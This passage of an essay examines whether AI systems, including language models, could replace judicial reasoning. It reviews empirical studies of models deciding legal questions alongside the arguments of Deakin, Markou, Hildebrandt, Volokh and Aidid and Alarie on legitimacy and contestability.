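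Such percentages often measure different tasks. Masha Medvedeva, who according to the journal wrote the reply to Deakin and Markou, has built such systems. In 2023 she, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols distinguished three tasks that researchers call prediction. A program can find the verdict in the text of a judgment, sort finished judgments by outcome with the verdict removed, or forecast a decision from documents that existed before it. Only the last would help someone deciding whether to sue. A much-cited 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights, which achieved 79% accuracy, sorted finished judgments, as did the Canadian research on employment status.

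Even a genuine forecast of a result doesn't explain the legal reasons for it. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), lawyers disagreed with software's choice of passages as the grounds for a classifier's results in human rights cases. Average accuracy is also very little guide to performance on cases that raise new points of law, because there are few of them. If three disputes in a hundred raise a new point and a program gets all three wrong, it can still score 97%. Deakin and Markou can therefore accept all these figures, but the figures don't support the limit they propose either, because none of the studies was designed to measure performance on new points of law.

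### Giving a language model the new judgment

Language models are a harder test for the 2022 argument. Developers train them by backpropagation, but a user can later paste a new judgment into the prompt, and the model calculates its answer from that text and its existing weights, without retraining. If a user tells a model that the Supreme Court now ignores unused substitution clauses, the model can apply that ruling to the next courier's case straight away, however many older cases in its training data went the other way.

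Deakin and Markou inferred what a trained program could do from the fact that it learned from past data. The inference was reasonable for a model like the one above, which has no input for a new fact and so cannot respond to it. A language model, however, takes in and produces natural language, the resource that Deakin and Markou thought judges relied on. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, describe the corresponding shift in research from storing people's interpretations to generating interpretations automatically.

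Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether a model would follow authority in this way. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rerun an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the description made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as was also true of law students who had taken part. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

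Their later experiment tested newer models, including GPT-5, on which American state's law governed a claim over a car accident. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the models applied the rules without error, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law. An error meant any departure from the law as written, although some of the rules were flexible standards that may allow a judge to depart from the obvious result. Posner doubts that the models' consistency is a virtue. He said law students are rigid in the same way and asked his audience whether they would want students as judges.

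These experiments seriously weaken Binns's contrast as an objection to language models, because changing the legal materials immediately changed the result. They provide less evidence about forward-propagation, because in both experiments the existing law already indicated an answer and the participants only had to follow it.

An experiment that Lawfare published comes closer. A language model answered questions from the oral argument in *TikTok v. Garland*, the challenge to the American law forcing TikTok's sale. For one question, it had to distinguish *Lamont*, a precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad, which meant explaining why *Lamont* did not govern the new case. The model's first answer contained arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him. Distinguishing a precedent is a large part of what Deakin and Markou mean by forward-propagation,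 so this result counts directly against their prediction.

The experiment covered only one case, though, and the hearing and judgment had been public since 2024, so the model may have been trained on the arguments. A stricter test would have a model argue a landmark case after training only on text from before the decision. The model also had trouble with questions that contained a fabricated holding (a holding is the point of law that a case decides).

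A model given past cases as text may imitate their outcomes without checking whether the reasons apply to the new case. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested three models on close calls about refunds, warranties and similar claims, giving them written rules and some earlier decisions. The recorded outcomes of similar cases shifted all three models towards the same outcome in the new case. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the shift was tens of points when the earlier cases were near-copies of the request, and much smaller when they were not. In the two models where the researchers also measured the effect of the earlier cases' facts, those facts shifted decisions the other way. The result does not transfer neatly to law, because a customer-service policy has no hierarchy of courts. But a legal system that gave its models old decisions would face the same risk of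 repeating one that had been recorded wrongly or that a higher court had since reversed.

### When no precedent fits

A judge with a new case sometimes has to begin by admitting that no earlier decision settles it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models can do the same by asking them to identify a holding when the legal authority for a correct answer was missing. Most language models still chose a holding, some of them in more than four out of five of these cases. Among a separate class of "decision models", the most cautious chose one in fewer than one in three. Pairing the two types halved the strongest language model's wrong citations, so better engineering can probably remove much of this fault.

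Open concepts such as "reasonable" have been less of an obstacle than Deakin and Markou's first chapter implied. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about legal reasonableness to 26 models and to human participants, and the models' answers generally tracked the human ones. Another comparison, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did. If a contract refers to a reasonable time for delivery, a model that reliably reproduces the common view could be very useful. But when a point of law is unsettled, the parties go to an appeal court because of the disagreement, which a uniform answer conceals.

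The evidence is mixed on how uniform the answers are. *Generative Gap Filling* found that they converged across different models, settings and prompts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, a question from an American insurance case. The model answered with an unqualified yes, but under other prompts it gave the opposite answer, with a tidy explanation. Both papers could be right if models agree on most questions but answer inconsistently on the closest ones, which are the questions that most need a judge.

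Models may also lean towards whatever courts usually decide. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of free-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights, found that the model it tested tended to default to the majority outcome. It could therefore misjudge the minority of cases in which a government was entitled to restrict speech. This is the old weakness of the statistical forecaster, now accompanied by fluent reasons. Much of the model's reasoning was also hidden from the researchers, who warn that the reasons it gave may not be the ones that produced its answer. (Posner says the same of AI judges in general. Legal realists said it of human ones.)

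Exams for judges may be a more direct measure, but the results are hard to trust when language models do the marking. *Magis-Bench* (2026) gave 23 models 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts, and the best scored under 70% of the maximum. Four language models marked the answers and agreed almost perfectly on the ranking. Their agreement is weak evidence that the marks were right, because the European study found that model graders agree with one another far more than with trained human annotators, and are too generous on proportionality, the hardest step. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced Polish adjudicators read judgments that models had written for a qualifying exam. They found "cardinal errors", and their marks differed substantially from the automatic ones. The models in that study are now more than a year old, and poor drafting is the sort of fault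 that tends to disappear in newer models.

Better models alone would not settle which way to extend a rule. In the underwear case, a present-day model could write a competent argument for confining *Donoghue* to things people swallow and another for applying it to clothes. The judges had to choose between them, and nobody could have checked that choice for accuracy, because the law contained no answer until they gave one. Markou still maintains that machine learning and forward-propagation operate differently and that the gap between them is "not a technical lag". But he concedes that people who call the present limits temporary are "probably right in some form", and he no longer bases his argument on what computers cannot do.

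## Whether automated judgment would still be law

Deakin and Markou would object to putting a machine in charge of a court even if it could extend precedents as well as any judge, because part of their case is that accuracy alone cannot make a court legitimate. A court can take away someone's home or liberty. They call this power material but also "symbolic", a term they take from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. For example, a conviction for theft can send a person to prison, and it also officially makes her a thief.

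On their test, legitimacy depends on a society's procedural expectations, which they accept are contingent and socially constructed. Rulings by software would therefore pass the test if most people came to regard them as fair.

They also cite the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that a rule's legal validity never settles whether people ought to obey it, so law must always face moral scrutiny. Deakin and Markou fear that this scrutiny would no longer restrain abuses of power if the judges were machines, particularly "black box" ones that nobody can inspect. Yet a citizen can condemn an unjust ruling even if a machine produced it. Opacity would, however, make the ruling harder to contest, because she would lack the information she needs to say where it went wrong.

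### Simulation and judgment

Deakin and Markou take their account of contestability from Mireille Hildebrandt, who warned in 2017 against mistaking the "mathematical simulation of legal judgment for legal judgment itself". She accepts that machines may become very good at the simulation, but says that judgment depends on people being able to contest any particular interpretation of the law.

In *Code-Driven Law*, her chapter in the book, Hildebrandt (2020) traces this to the open language of legal rules. The text of a rule does not settle which of its possible readings applies, so somebody has to choose one and give reasons, and anyone the choice affects can argue for another. Disputes also have to end, so somebody must have the final say. Under the rule of law, that is an independent court, not the legislature or the administration.

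A judgment also changes people's legal position. When a registrar declares a couple married, the declaration makes them married. Hildebrandt (2023) calls legal effect "performative" in this sense. A program might predict with 99% accuracy that a court will evict a tenant, but the tenant keeps her home until the court makes the order.

A forecast is not a judgment, but a parliament could give a program's output the legal force of a court order. The test would be whether the tenant could see the reasons, propose another reading and put it to an independent body with the power to adopt it. A language model that wrote reasons could meet that test if its decisions could be appealed to human judges, while a human official whose decisions were final would fail it. Hildebrandt's distinction therefore rules out unappealable automated decisions much more clearly than it rules out automation in the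 lower courts.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to any AI judge, even one that accurately predicts what a good human judge would decide. Its predictions would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Many people share the intuition that a litigant deserves a decision made for the reasons that justify it. But the legal realists' doubts about human judges' stated reasons make this intuition hard to turn into a rule for courts.

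### The "rule of technology"

Deakin and Markou conclude that replacing juridical reasoning with computation would subordinate the rule of law to a "rule of technology". They rely on the French labour lawyer Alain Supiot, who describes law as a technique for humanising technology. For example, artificial light let factory owners run their machines all night, and legislatures responded by limiting working hours. Law needs some independence from the technology to set such limits, and a court that ran on a vendor's software might have less of it.

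Markou and Deakin similarly warn that the pursuit of a legal singularity could compromise law's autonomy. They see an urgent need to find institutions that can maintain the boundary between law and technology, but admit that the search may fail. They write that no principle of social organisation guarantees that the rule of law will survive current technological changes.

This is compatible with their charge that the pursuit wastes resources, because a project that cannot succeed can still threaten the legal system if a government adopts software that works badly. Markou cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that spread people's annual income evenly over the year to decide whether they had received too much in benefits. It billed many people with irregular earnings for debts they did not owe. The charge of waste is weaker, because a tool can fall far short of functional completeness and still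 be worth its cost.

### *State v Loomis*

Deakin and Markou's example of an opaque tool is COMPAS, the risk-assessment software in *State v Loomis* (2016). As Hildebrandt describes it, a private company trained an algorithm on reoffending data covering 137 possibly relevant features. Seven of them correlated strongly with reoffending, each with its own weight. The software calculates a person's risk score from a small set of data and an interview.

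A Wisconsin judge who had seen Eric Loomis's high scores sentenced him to six years. Loomis complained that he could not challenge how the software calculated the scores because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges could consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence and the report containing them warned of the software's limitations.

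The Loomis case supports a narrower objection than the one Deakin and Markou make. A human judge sentenced Loomis, who was able to appeal. The formula's secrecy protected a company's commercial interests. A legislature could end that secrecy by requiring vendors to publish their formulas, and a formula with seven published weights would be easier to inspect than a judge's intuition.

Markou's 2026 paper draws a broader objection from the Loomis case, one that would apply even if the score were accurate and public. He argues that once the score is on file, a judge can defend following it by pointing to the statistics, but has to justify departing from it to colleagues and appeal courts. Reasons about managing future risk gradually replace reasons about the offence and the law. This is plausible, but he offers no sentencing data to support it, and a printed table of recommended sentences could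 put the same pressure on judges. He also treats Loomis's ability to bring his challenge as evidence that the courts remain partly open.

### Two other routes to the same conclusion

Hildebrandt's chapter is mainly about what she calls code-driven law, which is rules that a legislature, agency or contracting party writes as software. Under an ordinary benefits statute, parliament enacts the rule, officials apply it, and a court decides what it means if somebody objects. Hildebrandt argues that when software stops a payment automatically, enactment, interpretation and application become a single step. The programmers have to fix the meaning of every term in advance, but they cannot foresee every claimant's circumstances.

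She thinks this could cause a surge of lawsuits from people whose situation the code misdescribed, and that legislatures might respond by restricting the right to sue. At a minimum, she wants people to have an effective appeal to an independent court, an explanation of the system's logic and a legal justification for the decision. The last two differ because an official can explain exactly how the software calculated a payment without showing that the claimant wasn't legally entitled to more.

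Hildebrandt concludes that law is not computable "in any final sense", because programmers could compute it in different ways with different consequences for people. She argues that in a democracy the people and the courts, not software developers, should choose between those ways.

Jennifer Cobbe takes a much less flattering view of law. According to Deakin and Markou, she doubts that algorithms can replace lawyers and judges but does not think technical limits are the main issue. She argues that law has long entrenched the power of capital and shielded established interests from challenge, and that developers who treat it as a slow and costly service to be optimised will mainly make it better at doing so. Her argument is hard to reconcile with a defence of the courts as they are. It also depends on who commissions the software, since a program built for a tenants' union need not serve the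 same interests as one built for landlords.

### Volokh's contest

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would assess a program's fitness to judge by the quality of its opinions. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average judges would write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would assess them without knowing which came from the program. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge. Volokh does not ask it to match the best judges, because the courts could not fill every post with them. For a seat on the US Supreme Court, he would compare it with the average candidate for that job.

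The panel would judge the opinions by how persuasive they were. Volokh reasons that a program able to write winning briefs could write an argument for each possible result and then pick the most persuasive one. He says that an expert persuaded by that argument has concluded that the result is correct.

He would introduce the technology in stages, first for courtroom interpreting, then for briefs, and then for draft opinions. He would let the program decide cases itself only when judges were consistently adopting its drafts. He expects that AI judges would have to give written reasons to be credible, accepts that constitutions would probably have to change, and worries about hacking. But he thinks justice could become cheaper, quicker, less prone to some kinds of bias, and more accessible to poor and middle-class litigants.

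Written reasons would give the losing side something to contest, so Volokh is closer to Hildebrandt than his indifference to method suggests. But his contest could easily miss serious errors. A program that went badly wrong in one case in fifty would get through ten randomly chosen cases without such an error about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Its blind spots would then recur in every court that used it, not just in the cases one judge hears. Testing on more cases would help, and a correction could also reach every court at once. But some faults will be found only when a litigant with something to lose looks for them. Volokh's proposal therefore needs appeals to somebody other than the same program, for accuracy as well as legitimacy.

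### Aidid and Alarie's defence

In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, slides presenting the ideas of their 2023 book, Aidid and Alarie define the legal singularity as a future in which technology facilitates "the ongoing functional completeness of the law". "Ongoing" allows for law that keeps changing, so the idea is harder to refute than Alarie's 2016 forecast. Aidid and Alarie promise fairer law, better dispute resolution and "universal legal literacy". Aidid told the University of Toronto Faculty of Law that people would have a "real-time sense of their legal rights and obligations".

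In the book's fifth chapter, Aidid and Alarie respond that the critics are protecting an image of law that does not match reality, according to Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 5)*, a summary from Alarie's own company. They say that law is already complex and that many people struggle to find out what it requires. They argue that computational law would rely on established rules and established facts, as traditional reasoning does, and that it could reduce uncertainty even if it might not replace human judgment.

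Markou, an opponent, reports sharper passages from Aidid and Alarie, with page references. They accuse the critics of defending complexity for its own sake, in a system where judges and lawyers are an elite who decipher the law and everyone else has a minor role. Deakin and Markou had described legal reasoning as experimentation. Aidid and Alarie reply that the experiments are on litigants, whose "life, liberty or property" is at stake. They cite research on American employment-status cases as evidence that traditional reasoning produces predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. Another critic, Robert Weber, fears that the singularity would make law less predictable. Aidid and Alarie answer that ordinary people cannot predict the law now.

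The value of contestability can also support the use of legal AI. A courier who believes a firm owes her the minimum wage can contest her status only if she knows the rule, can afford advice or manage without it, and can wait for a hearing. If she would never have gone to court, lawyers' freedom to argue about the meaning of "worker" does little for her. A free program that told both her and the firm that she would very probably win would give the firm a good reason to pay, and she could enforce her right without suing.

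### Markou's reply

Markou responds that Aidid and Alarie have answered an argument he and Deakin did not make. Their chapter treats him and Deakin as believing that legal reasoning has an unquantifiable essence, but Markou says he and Deakin were arguing about how law operates.

That fairly describes *Ex Machina Lex*, with its argument about reflexivity. But the book's opening chapter, by Deakin and Markou, quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas on meaning that people can reach only through interpretation. It also suggests that mathematical logic may not capture the "situation-specific understanding" in legal reasoning. Aidid and Alarie had some reason to read the chapter as claiming that computation misses something essential.

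Markou adds in his reply that the singularity would replace law and so could not perfect it. He thinks it is irrelevant that a program uses the same rules and facts, because Luhmann's account focuses on how legal decisions connect and how people revise the rules. He also borrows Luhmann's distinction between two kinds of expectation. Someone who expects a dry day and gets wet will revise her forecast, but she won't conclude that theft is now allowed if her bicycle is stolen. Law maintains the second kind of expectation, and hearings, reasons and appeals give people time to decide whether to uphold a rule or change it.

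Markou calls these delays and procedures "structured friction" and regards them as part of what law is. A system that monitored conduct, predicted it and continually updated its instructions would treat a breach as data for its next prediction. He thinks this would be a system of control and no longer law, even if it kept the vocabulary of rules and rights. He also argues that it would not remove discretion, because the people who choose the data and set the thresholds would exercise it instead. HMRC exercised this kind of discretion when it decided how much weight its employment-status tool should give to a right to reject substitutes.

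He thanks Deakin for comments on a draft, which does not tell us whether Deakin agrees with the paper.

The claim that such a system would no longer be law depends on accepting Luhmann's account of law. Markou concedes that the system's decisions might still be formally valid. He also concedes that people could reasonably debate whether the replacement would be better, and his definition of law cannot settle that debate. His argument fits continuous automatic enforcement much better than a program that tells a courier her chances of success, and he acknowledges that Aidid and Alarie expect judges to go on judging. Some friction is also only time spent waiting, since an appeal court needs time to reconsider a rule but doesn't need the claimant to have waited two years for her first hearing. Markou accepts that speed is sometimes justified but gives no general way to tell useful delay from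 useless delay.

Markou agrees that courts are expensive, slow and unevenly accessible, and that those least able to absorb the harm suffer most. He replies that access to the new infrastructure would be even more unequal, because officials and vendors would shape it through procurement, data partnerships and the management of models. This compares people's ability to use the courts with their influence over how the software is run. The courier wants her wages, and she has little say in how the courts are run either. Whether software would help more people like her to get paid is an empirical question, and Markou gives no figures. His detailed proposals would control the software without making it cheaper to go to court. One is a right to have an automated decision reviewed by a different system, operated by a different body, which he admits would cost more than an internal appeal.

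So Deakin does not answer the access-to-justice point, which remains a good reason to try predictive tools. But he argues persuasively that people should be able to challenge the categories and thresholds in those tools as well as individual results. If a threshold wrongly excludes a whole group of couriers, making each of them appeal separately is wasteful.

### What courts already allow

Some judges already use language models. *The "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in his judgment. He called it "jolly useful". He already knew what the paragraph should say, so he could check it more easily than a judge new to the subject could have. In the United States, Judge Kevin Newsom has consulted language models about the meaning of key terms in at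 least two opinions, including one in the insurance case about the trampoline.

Official rules keep a person in charge of judging. The judiciary's guidance for England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. The EU's AI Act (2024) classes software as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Its preamble says that such tools may support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision.

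This matches the middle of Volokh's sequence, where the program assists and the judge decides. Aidid and Alarie's more modest statements also fit it, as does the position of Markou, who would allow automated outputs to prompt a judge's reasons but not replace them.

The harder problem is whether the person in charge is really deciding. Hildebrandt asks when a decision should count as automated because the official who made it did not understand the software or had no power to depart from its output. The EU's Court of Justice gave a partial answer in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A judge who adopts nearly every draft she receives is in much the same position as that lender, even if she signs each judgment.
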